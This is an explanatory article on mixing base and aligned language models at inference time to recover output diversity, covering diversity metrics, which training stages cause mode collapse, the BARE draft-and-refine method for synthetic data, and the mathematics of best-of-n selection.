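# Combining base and aligned language models at inference time to regain diversity

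## What does alignment training take away, and why bring the base model back?

Combining base and aligned language models at inference time (when people use a model) means generating text with both the base model, which developers have not yet trained to act as an assistant, and the aligned model that this training produces. The aligned model gives better but less varied answers than the base model. Methods that combine the two try to get both quality and variety, usually without training either model further. They matter most when someone wants many answers to the same request, for example to collect story ideas, create synthetic training data or simulate survey respondents.

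A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, by replacing each logit $z_a$ with $e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. A sampling program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

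$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Since every draw is random, the same prompt can lead to a different answer each time. The answers vary more when the model spreads its probability more widely at each step.

A base model has been through pretraining only, in which it learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with three more questions, as on a page of homework. An aligned model (some papers call it an "instruct model") is the same network after further training, typically in up to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it on prompts paired with good answers. In preference optimisation, they train it on pairs of answers with one marked as better, usually through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer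 relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics.

The aligned model follows instructions far better than the base model, but its answers to any one prompt are much more alike, which researchers often call mode collapse. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for a summer trip destination in the United States. The base model names different places on different runs, while the aligned model tends to name the same one.

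### Diversity belongs to a set, quality to an answer

Diversity is how much several answers to the same prompt differ. Quality is how good each answer is on its own, as scored by people, a checkable test, or a judge or reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer). The quality of a set is usually the average of its answers' scores.

Lexical diversity (variety in wording) and semantic diversity (variety in meaning) can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories that models wrote from the same prompts. One aligned model's stories varied more in wording than its base model's (0.80 against 0.23 on a measure of lexical diversity) but less in meaning (0.20 against 0.54 on a measure of semantic diversity).

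Three measures of semantic diversity recur in this literature. One, from *NoveltyBench* (2025), counts distinct clusters of answers. Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. The benchmark's developers had people judge pairs of answers by that rule, then used 1,000 of the pairs to train a classifier that sorts any set of answers into clusters. Ten answers in three clusters score 3. The count is easy to read, but the classifier's mistakes carry over into it. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) put the classifier's accuracy at 79%.

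Another measure is average embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and answers with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the measure is the mean over all pairs, 45 of them for ten answers. Papers often report one minus this mean, so that higher means more diverse.

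The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed from the way ecologists count species, estimates the effective number of different items in a set. One fills an $n \times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every pair of answers, each answer having similarity 1 with itself, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$. If no similarity is negative and the table is of the standard kind (positive semidefinite), these are non-negative numbers that add up to one, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

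$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. If the answers have nothing in common, then $s = 0$, both eigenvalues are 0.5, and the score is 2. If they are identical, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the score is 1. At $s = 0.5$, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives about 1.75 effective answers. At $s = 0.8$, the score drops to about 1.38.

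For larger sets, the Vendi score has an advantage over average dissimilarity. If a set consists of equal-sized groups with nothing in common between them, going from two groups to four to eight doubles the Vendi score each time, while average dissimilarity rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875. Neither metric measures quality. Ten unrelated pieces of nonsense would score very well on both, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score alongside a quality metric.

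### How large the gap is

Wang and colleagues ran a small pilot on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and its aligned version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They sampled ten answers from each model to each of a set of open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They then counted clusters of answers with the NoveltyBench classifier and scored every answer with a separate reward model.

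| Model | Distinct clusters in ten answers | Average reward per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (aligned) | 2.58 | 7.62 |

Someone who asks the aligned model the same question ten times gets between two and three different answers, while the base model gives about eight, most of them poor. Wang and colleagues express the quality gap as a ratio of 5.95 to one, but the difference of 6.3 points is the safer figure because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. The cluster counts can also overstate the base model's useful diversity, since answers that wander off the subject differ from one another too.

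The narrowing appears in the models' next-token probabilities as well as in their finished answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. Alignment cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and the cut could be much deeper at the start of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2. They also found that a base model narrows in a similar way when given a short opening in an assistant's style. They hypothesize that alignment mostly steers generation onto predictable paths that the base model already contained. If that is right, the diversity of an answer depends a good deal on which model writes the first few words.

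### Which stage of training removes it

Some developers release a model's checkpoints after each stage of training, so researchers can measure how diversity falls along the way. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo and OLMo 2, two fully open model families. They chose 53 story-writing prompts from an online forum, each with 50 stories by people, and had every checkpoint write 50 stories per prompt. Each generated story began with the first 20 tokens of a human one, because without them a base model often repeats itself or writes something other than a story.

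Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both reduced diversity, DPO by considerably more. RLVR, the last stage, had little effect. Two measures that compare the generated stories with the human ones provide the clearest evidence. Recall is roughly the share of human stories that lie within the range of what the model writes, and MAUVE mixes quality with diversity. Peeperkorn and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences is mainly responsible for the gap.

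Later measurements complicate that. Khoriaty and colleagues tested the same OLMo 2 pipeline on general instructions and found the largest drop in diversity at supervised fine-tuning. Their score reflects how hard an answer is for a separate model to predict after it has read the other answers, weighted by how coherent the answers are. Karouzos and colleagues followed the newer Olmo 3 through 15 tasks, using average embedding distance, and found different patterns for two versions of the model. The "Think" version, which reasons at length before it answers, was trained in its first stage on the outputs of only two other models. The "Instruct" version was trained on broader data. The table shows the percentage of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage.

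| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, instructions (Khoriaty and colleagues) | 68 | 59 | 58 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | 62 | 39 | 34 |

The disagreement over OLMo 2 may come partly from the set-up. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model bare instructions, with no story opening to keep it on task, so the change they measured at the first stage probably includes the shift from rambling to answering at all. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Olmo 3 pattern to training data. If a model's diversity has already collapsed at the first stage, DPO has little left to remove. In all three studies, the final reinforcement stage changes diversity little on average. Even models made by applying reinforcement directly to the base model, without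 the other stages, kept 93% of its diversity, but they were much less accurate. They solved 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the Think version.

Some of the diversity that alignment removes comes from wrong answers and doesn't need to be restored. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers, using tasks with checkable results. Less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 57 to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following exact formatting instructions. Stories have no correct answer to check against, and they showed the sharpest trade-off between diversity and quality. The Vendi score for 16 stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while a judge model preferred the aligned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

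### Why a higher temperature does not bring it back

The obvious remedy is a setting called temperature, which every sampling program has. It raises each probability $q(a)$ to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they again add up to one:

$$q_T(a) = \frac{q(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b q(b)^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ nothing changes. Higher values flatten the distribution, so rare tokens come up more often.

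This would work if alignment were only a kind of sharpening. Preference training usually rewards preferred answers and penalises drift from a reference model, which is the model as it stood before that stage. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the known form of the ideal result, with $r$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty:

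$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

Small differences in reward become large differences in probability. If two answers were equally likely before training and their rewards differ by one point, training with $\beta = 0.1$ makes the higher-reward answer about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Skobelev and colleagues also cite evidence that human annotators prefer answers that already have high probability under a base model, even among equally correct ones. If the reward consisted only of this preference, $r = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the trained model would be the reference model raised to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$, and sampling whole answers at temperature $1 + \alpha/\beta$ would recover the reference model exactly.

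Real rewards also change how answers rank against each other, based on tone, format, helpfulness and much else, and temperature cannot change that ranking. Skobelev and colleagues show this with six possible outcomes. The model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02, while the target probabilities are 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.30. By their measure of effective number, the target is as diverse as four equally likely outcomes. A temperature of about 1.5 gives the model the same effective number, so the two would have equal diversity scores. But the sixth outcome, which is tied for most likely in the target, is still the least likely in the model, with a probability below 5%.

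Raising the temperature also makes unlikely tokens more probable, whether they are good or bad. In most contexts, grammar and sense allow only a few of the many thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, but softmax gives every token some probability. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) shows that flattening the distribution therefore lets many unacceptable tokens into the text. Coverage of good text may rise at first, but past some temperature it falls, often to below where it started. In an experiment on OLMo, *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that a temperature of about 1.9 matched the entropy of the training data, but the resulting text was less plausible than the data by two separate measures. According to Wang and colleagues, the diversity gained from a moderate increase is mostly in phrasing.

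More training can help. Skobelev and colleagues brought four instruction-tuned models close to human levels of variety by fine-tuning them on people's survey responses, but this requires data from the population one wants to imitate. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", because the Think models regained no diversity across the tasks as a whole when made to answer without reasoning first. This is good evidence about what one set of weights can do, but it doesn't cover adding a second model that never had the training that reduced diversity.

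The base model is such a second model, and for open-weight families it is often a free download. It has its own ranking of the alternatives, which is what temperature lacks, and West and Potts reported in 2025 that base models beat aligned ones at randomness and creativity. It also agrees with its aligned version on most next tokens, which makes it feasible to mix the two even within a sentence. Researchers have joined them at five places:

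- Whole drafts: the base model writes a complete answer and the aligned model rewrites it.
- Selection: the base model writes many answers, and an aligned model or a reward model keeps the good ones unchanged.
- Probabilities: both models compute probabilities for the next token, and the sampling program draws from a weighted combination.
- Tokens: a rule known as a router decides, word by word, which model writes next.
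- Segments: the models take turns over longer stretches, so that one might write an opening and the other carry on from it.

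## How does a base model draft and an aligned model refine synthetic training data?

Synthetic training data is text that one model generates for training another. Variety matters because a model learns little more from a thousand near-copies of one maths problem than from the first few. Developers who generate data with aligned models usually add variety by putting different existing examples, known as seeds, into each prompt. This can require many seeds; OSS-Instruct, a method for generating programming exercises, uses 80,000 code snippets.

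Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) tried to generate synthetic training data from only three examples. Their method, Base-Refine (BARE), uses a base model for variety and an aligned model for quality. They presented it at a workshop of ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, in *BARE: Leveraging Base Language Models for Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation*.

### A draft and a rewrite

For school mathematics, the base model's prompt opens with a short description of the kind of problem wanted, followed by three worked examples from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems. Markers show where each example starts and ends, and the prompt stops just after the marker that opens a fourth. The base model then writes a new problem and a solution. The sampling program reruns the same prompt for each draft, so no draft depends on an earlier one. The examples set the format, and random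 sampling at a temperature of 0.7 makes the drafts differ.

An aligned model then receives each draft separately, along with the same three examples. Its instructions are to bring the problem closer to the examples in style, remove ambiguities and correct errors, with the restriction "Do not change the theme of the problem." This restriction is meant to preserve the base model's variety in the finished dataset. The aligned model rewrites every draft, even a bad one, and BARE uses the result as a training example.

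In Zhu and colleagues' example, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B wrote a problem asking how many buses a school must rent to take 45 first-grade students on a field trip if each bus holds at most 23. The draft solution divided 45 by 23, got 1, put the other 22 students in a school van that the problem hadn't mentioned, and gave the answer as 1. The refiner, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, added a condition to the problem that the school has no van or other vehicle for the remaining students. It also rewrote the solution to put 23 students in one bus and 22 in a second, and answered 2.

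The refined problem is correct and keeps the base model's field trip and numbers, but it is a little clumsier than necessary. The original question was clear enough and only the solution was wrong, but the refiner added the draft's imaginary van to the question to rule it out.

### Variety and realism

Zhu and colleagues measured diversity by average embedding similarity, where lower means more diverse. For 1,000 maths problems, the average was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for the aligned model, even though the base model was sampled at a lower temperature (0.7 against 1.0, the highest at which the aligned Llama models stayed coherent). *Think Less, Label Better* (2025) found a similar contrast in telecommunications questions, with averages of 0.35 for a base model and 0.65 for a smaller aligned one.

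To measure the quality of individual examples, they introduced the indistinguishability rate, which is how often a strong aligned model such as GPT-4o fails to pick out one synthetic example mixed with three real ones. Random guessing would fail 75% of the time, so a rate of 75% means the model spots synthetic examples no better than chance.

The table gives both measures for the 70B models, with Llama as the refiner. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, used here for a task in which a model predicts a program's output from a description and a test input. Enron is a collection of emails to sort into spam and legitimate mail, and Newsgroups contains messages from 20 online discussion groups.

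| Task | Similarity: aligned | Similarity: base | Similarity: BARE | Indistinguishable: aligned | Indistinguishable: base | Indistinguishable: BARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.421 | 0.313 | 0.305 | 51% | 44% | 54% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.389 | 0.477 | 0.481 | 49% | 57% | 64% |
| Enron | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.406 | 85% | 74.5% | 82% |
| Newsgroups | 0.246 | 0.162 | 0.134 | 82% | 78% | 93% |

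Both comparisons reverse on LiveCodeBench. Zhu and colleagues found that the base model's drafts repeated phrases from the examples in its prompt. This copying made the drafts more alike, but also harder to tell from real data, since the copied phrases came from real data.

A rate above 75%, as on Enron and Newsgroups, means the judge picked a real example more often than it would by guessing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this happens when a model produces very typical examples, because real data includes odd ones that a judge may take for fakes. The measure therefore partly rewards typical examples, which is a drawback in a study of diversity. It also does not directly test whether a maths solution is right.

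Refinement raised the rate on every task and barely changed the similarity on maths and code. On Enron, however, refining with Llama erased more than half of the base model's advantage in diversity. On Newsgroups, refining the 70B drafts with GPT-4o raised their similarity from 0.162 to 0.285, above the aligned model's 0.246. These results only partly support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that refinement preserves the base model's diversity.

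Other work gives some support to the idea that rewriting can preserve variety. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a model rewrote real online posts to remove toxic content. The average overlap in word pairs between two posts was 0.0037 before rewriting and 0.0038 after, compared with 0.012 for conversations that a model had made up from scratch. Much of the sameness seems to arise when an aligned model chooses a subject, which it doesn't have to do when it edits existing text.

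### What a small model learned from the data

To find out whether the data is useful for training, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small aligned model, on 1,000 examples from each source and tested it on 500 GSM8K problems.

| Source of the 1,000 training examples | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None (the small model as it was) | 21.8% |
| Llama 70B aligned | 17.8% |
| Llama 70B base | 22.4% |
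| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| Human-written GSM8K problems | 26.6% |
| BARE: Llama 70B base, refined by Llama 70B aligned | 29.8% |
| BARE: Llama 8B base, refined by GPT-4o | 32.8% |
| BARE: Llama 70B base, refined by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

(The running text of the paper puts the all-Llama 70B pipeline at 32.8%, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to the 8B base model with GPT-4o.)

With a test this size, some of the differences could be luck in which problems happened to be on it. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ problems, the standard error is

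$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that solves 30% of 500 problems, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, and for the difference between two such models it is about 2.9. A gap would need to be nearly 6 points to clear the usual 95% threshold. This estimate is slightly too strict, because the models answered the same problems and probably tended to get the same ones right. But it doesn't account for the somewhat different results that would come from generating the data and training the model again.

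The headline "101% improvement" over data from aligned models alone is a rise from 17.8% to 35.8%. This compares GPT-4o refining base-model drafts with a Llama model working alone, so the gain attributed to BARE also includes the difference between GPT-4o and Llama. The 17.8% baseline is also unusually low, because training on the Llama data left the small model worse than it was with no training. When both methods use the same aligned model, the gain is 12.0 points for Llama (17.8% to 29.8%, a 67% relative gain) and 13.4 points for GPT-4o (22.4% to 35.8%, or 60%). Both gains are still large, at more than four standard errors each.

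Training on BARE's data also worked better than training on human-written problems, but that advantage may not require a base model. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 wrote one variation on every GSM8K training problem and a GPT-5 model wrote the solutions. A small Llama model trained on this data beat the same model trained on the original problems. So part of BARE's lead over human data may come from having a strong aligned model write the solutions.

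### How much of the gain comes from the base model

Even the like-for-like comparisons mix two changes, because BARE adds a base model and also gives every example a second pass. To separate their effects, Zhu and colleagues kept both steps but replaced the base model with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so that an aligned model both drafted and refined the examples.

| Who refines | Aligned model drafts | Base model drafts | Difference |
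|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B aligned | 25.4% | 29.8% | 4.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 35.8% | 5.0 points |

GPT-4o's rewriting accounts for about 13 points of the headline 18-point gain, and the base model for 5. With Llama as the refiner, rewriting accounts for about 7.6 points and the base model for 4.4. Refining the aligned model's drafts did not make them more varied (the average similarity stayed at 0.42), but it did make them better training data. GPT-4o's rewrites of those drafts scored a point higher than the all-Llama version of BARE.

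Each difference in the table is about 1.6 standard errors, so neither is conclusive alone. The base model was ahead with both refiners, and by 4.6 points with no refiner (22.4% against 17.8%), which makes a real effect more likely. The comparison without a refiner is less certain, because the results of this experiment list the unrefined aligned data at 22.4% instead of 17.8%, which would eliminate the difference. The discrepancy may come from a second run or a copying error. Based on these three small comparisons, a contribution of 4 or 5 points is a reasonable but tentative estimate.

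The experiment also can't show whether the base model invents new problems or partly reproduces old ones. The GSM8K problems have been public since 2021, so a base model's pretraining data may include them.

### Results on other tasks

Two further tests used retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT), which trains a model to answer questions from documents that a search returns. An aligned model usually writes the practice questions, but Zhu and colleagues had BARE write ten for each of 100 simulated searches. They then tested the trained model on HotpotQA (short factual questions about Wikipedia articles) and PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts). The table includes both tests, again with Llama models as refiners. The Enron figures are F1 scores out of 100, which balance missed spam against false alarms. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

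| Task | Test items | 8B aligned | 8B base | 8B BARE | 70B aligned | 70B base | 70B BARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 100 | 49 | 50 | 58 | 55 | 53 | 54 |
| PubMedQA | 100 | 72 | 68 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 79 |
| LiveCodeBench | 442 | 20.6 | 24.9 | 28.1 | 26.0 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| Enron | 500 | 75.3 | 79.0 | 87.2 | 84.8 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| Newsgroups | 500 | 26 | 41 | 40 | 30 | 29 | 49 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the HotpotQA result for the 8B models as an 18.4% improvement on the state of the art, which amounts to nine more correct answers on a 100-question test. The standard error of a difference on a test that size is about 7 points, so the gap could easily be chance, as could every other RAFT difference between BARE and the aligned model in the table.

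Model size seems to matter more than the kind of task. BARE beat the aligned model on all five tasks with the 8B models, but on only two of the five with the 70B models (three of six, counting GSM8K). Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to the refiner, since a model that is good at writing data may not be good at improving it. Using GPT-4o as the refiner instead improved the results from the 70B drafts on HotpotQA, LiveCodeBench and Enron, although on Enron BARE only matched the aligned model. On PubMedQA, the switch lowered accuracy from 79% to 63%.

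LiveCodeBench is the most puzzling case. With the 8B models, BARE leads by 7.5 points, or about 2.6 standard errors, which is one of the firmer results outside mathematics. Yet the base model's drafts were *less* diverse than the aligned model's (0.468 against 0.416, where higher means less diverse), and BARE's final data was hardly any more varied. Diversity as measured by embeddings therefore doesn't explain why the data was better. One possible explanation is that examples borrowing phrases from the benchmark are good preparation for it.

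The claim that 1,000 BARE examples make Llama-3.1-8B comparable with the best models of its size rests on the same result. Llama-3.1-8B reached 28.1%, while the two models Zhu and colleagues compare it with scored 32.7% and 32.4%. One of those used OSS-Instruct and its 80,000 snippets, so coming within five points with three seed examples is still impressive.

Generating more data did not obviously help. Zhu and colleagues used the 8B models to generate 10,000 examples for two of the tasks, and BARE still beat the aligned model, by 5.2 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.3 on PubMedQA. But accuracy was lower than with 1,000 examples (23.3% instead of 28.1% on LiveCodeBench, and 65.8% instead of 73% on PubMedQA), possibly because they had halved the number of passes over the data to save compute.

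### Can prompting do the same job?

If an aligned model's answers are too alike, one can also ask it for different ones. Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of doing so with GPT-4o:

- Persona prompting: the model writes each example in the role of a different invented person.
- Sequential prompting: the model sees its earlier examples and has to write something different.
- In-one prompting: the model writes many examples in a single response.
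- Dynamic examples: each prompt contains a different random choice of examples from a larger set of seeds.

Most of these methods produced maths problems that were more alike than the base model's, which had a similarity of 0.313. In-one prompting came fairly close at 0.347, and persona prompting matched the base model at 0.308, but Zhu and colleagues found that the personas mostly changed the story around a problem, not its content. This shows a limit of the measure, since an embedding may register a change from bakers to astronauts more strongly than a change in the arithmetic.

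They then trained models on data from plain GPT-4o and from the first three techniques, and compared them with BARE, which used an 8B base model to draft and GPT-4o to refine.

| Task | GPT-4o, plain | Sequential | In-one | Persona | BARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22% | 17% | 25% | 24% | 33% |
| LiveCodeBench | 23% | 24% | 21% | 21% | 27% |
| HotpotQA | 40% | 50% | 50% | 52% | 57% |
| PubMedQA | 71% | 67% | 67% | 62% | 72% |

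A chart in the paper shows 79% for BARE on PubMedQA, but the detailed results list 72% for this pair of models. At 72%, BARE is one question ahead of plain GPT-4o. Its only clear win is in maths, where it is about 8 points ahead of the best prompting technique.

Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4o got a second pass in BARE but only one pass in the prompting methods. The earlier ablation suggests that the second pass helps a lot. A stricter comparison would add refinement to in-one or persona prompting, and these results don't show how much of its lead BARE would keep.

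Temperature made little difference. Zhu and colleagues sampled the 8B aligned model at 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, and 0.5 produced the best training data on LiveCodeBench and PubMedQA. On PubMedQA it also scored higher than BARE, 75% to 73%.

### The advantage goes away with about 100 seeds

The results so far all used three seed examples. To test BARE with more, Zhu and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with seven seed sets, ranging from 3 examples to 3,000. Each prompt still contained three examples, now chosen at random from the set, and each dataset still had 1,000 problems. Both methods used the 70B Llama models.

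With more seeds, the aligned model's data caught up with BARE's. With three seeds, it gave 17.8%, compared with 29.8% for BARE. With the next two larger sets, it gave 28.4% and then 31.8%, compared with 33.0% and 36.8%. The two were about equal from around 100 seeds, and both reached 33.4% with 3,000. Varying the examples in the prompt evidently gave the aligned model's data the diversity that the base model gave BARE's.

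BARE's accuracy ranged from 29.8% to 36.8% across the seven sets, with no clear trend. If extra seeds make no difference to BARE, most of that variation is noise, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Any single result on this test, including the difference of 4 or 5 points in the ablation, may therefore not mean much.

Wang, Manole and colleagues offer independent evidence that the number of distinct seeds matters, though they used no base-model drafts. They made seven synthetic versions of GSM8K by having GPT-4.1 write variations on between 0.1% and 10% of its training problems as seeds. When there were fewer seeds, it wrote more variations on each, which kept the datasets about the same size. They scored each dataset on how evenly it covered the range of a reference set, and this diversity score correlated very strongly with the accuracy of a small model trained on the data ($r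 = 0.973$). How closely individual problems resembled the reference set had no significant relation to accuracy. The evidence is limited because there were only seven datasets, all from a single kind of variation, but it fits the view that an aligned model's data improves when something else supplies the variety.

For someone with 100 good examples, BARE offers little advantage over random prompting on this task. Zhu and colleagues point out that 100 seeds equaled 10% of the dataset they generated and that the crossover might come later for larger datasets, but they have not tested this.

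### Base-model drafts in later work

In BARE the base model writes both the question and a first answer, and the refiner may replace most of the answer. The variety that survives is mainly variety in the questions. A 2026 method for generating answers takes the opposite approach and steers *away* from the base model. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, started from about 250,000 requests that real people had sent to chatbots. To write the responses, they computed both models' probabilities at every step and chose the token $v$ with the highest value of

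$$\log P_{\text{aligned}}(v) - \log P_{\text{base}}(v)$$

To keep the text sensible, they considered only tokens with a reasonably high probability under the aligned model. The formula favours tokens that alignment training has made more likely, so it exaggerates an assistant's habits.

They trained three student models on responses from each of three teachers. In all nine pairings, the students had win rates 3 to 7 points higher than students trained on the teacher's ordinary responses, as measured by AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. This is consistent with BARE because people had already supplied a wide range of requests, so the responses only had to demonstrate how to follow instructions, which the base model does poorly.

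In *EPSVec* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a base model writes the text and a small aligned model only rejects poor samples. The pipeline generates substitutes for private text, such as customer reviews, with a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about any one record. The base model writes from two fixed examples while the program adjusts the model's internal activations towards the style of the private data.

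One experiment compared base and aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, using the same two examples and no adjustment of the activations. The base model scored 28.6 on MAUVE, which measures closeness to human text, and the aligned model scored 0.8. The aligned model's reviews kept opening in the same few ways, and a judge model rated them higher than real reviews, which suggests that they were too polished to pass as real.

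Yet the two sets of reviews were almost equally useful for training. A sentiment classifier trained on the base model's reviews labelled 86.3% of real reviews correctly, compared with 84.4% for one trained on the aligned model's. With the full method, the figures were 84.7% for the base model and 86.8% for the aligned model, even though the base model's reviews were still far closer to real ones. Learning to sort reviews into positive and negative probably doesn't require much variety. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that the aligned model's reviews were so plainly positive or negative that a classifier trained on real reviews labelled them almost perfectly, and such clear examples may work quite well as training data for this task.

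## What happens when the aligned model only selects among base-model samples?

A refiner that can rewrite a draft can also remove what made it different, as happened with the Enron and Newsgroups data. With selection, the aligned model, or a reward model in its place, only chooses which drafts to keep, so every word of the result comes from the base model. But selection can't repair a flawed draft. It would have had to discard the whole school-bus problem, even though its question was good.

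Early instruction datasets worked in a similar way, though without an aligned judge. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started from 175 hand-written tasks and had GPT-3, then a plain base model, write more than 52,000 new instructions with inputs and answers. A program with simple rules dropped any instruction whose wording overlapped too much with an earlier one, and any item that was too long, too short or repetitive. One of the researchers checked 200 of the results and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 54% also had a suitable input and a correct answer. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9.

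### What selection does to the probabilities

The simplest rule is a threshold: keep every answer that scores above it and discard the rest. If $A$ is the set of acceptable answers, the ones that remain follow the base model's distribution restricted to $A$:

$$P(y \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(A)} \quad \text{for } y \in A$$

This divides the probability of every acceptable answer by the same number, so their relative frequencies stay the same.

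Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps only the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact distribution for the case where no two answers tie. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single base-model sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then

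$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

The first term is the probability that none of the $n$ samples ranks above $y$, and the second subtracts the probability that they all rank below it.

Suppose a base model is asked for a summer destination. It gives an unusable answer 40% of the time and otherwise names one of four places. A threshold accepts all four places. A best-of-$n$ judge also scores all four above the unusable answers, but it scores better-known places higher.

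| Answer | Base model | Threshold | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 24% | 40% | 66.6% | 98.8% |
| Yellowstone | 18% | 30% | 22.0% | 1.2% |
| New Orleans | 12% | 20% | 6.8% | under 0.1% |
| Duluth | 6% | 10% | 1.9% | under 0.1% |
| Unusable | 40% | 0% | 2.6% | under 0.1% |
| Effective number of places | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

(The effective number is the exponential of the entropy over the four places, leaving out unusable answers.)

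The threshold removes the bad answers without changing the mix of places. Best-of-16 picks Hawaii almost every time, roughly as one would expect from the aligned model alone.

This narrowing comes from the judge's ranking. If the judge scored all four places equally and the program broke ties at random, best-of-16 would produce the same mix as the threshold. Any fixed ranking of equally good answers narrows the set as $n$ grows, even if it doesn't put familiar answers first. With the reverse ranking, best-of-16 would return Duluth 63% of the time. A ranking that puts familiar answers first narrows the set faster because its top answer is also the base model's most frequent one.

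A program can also select more gradually, by accepting each sample with a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. The accepted answers then follow $P_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to one, which is the target distribution of preference training when the base model is the reference. Selecting with a reward model therefore aligns the output without changing the weights, and it can again make the answers less diverse as it improves their quality.

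### The standard bound

Researchers usually measure how far best-of-$n$ moves from the base model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection made each one. Many papers put it at exactly

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by another route. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. A small divergence doesn't guarantee variety, though, because at $n = 10$ the lower-scoring answer has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being selected.

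The bound does limit the loss of variety if the base model has $L$ equally likely answers, since at least $L\,e^{(n-1)/n}/n$ effective answers must remain. The table gives this minimum as a share of $L$, next to the highest possible win rate. The win rate is how often the selected answer outscores a fresh sample from the base model, and Beirami and colleagues show that it can't exceed $n/(n+1)$.

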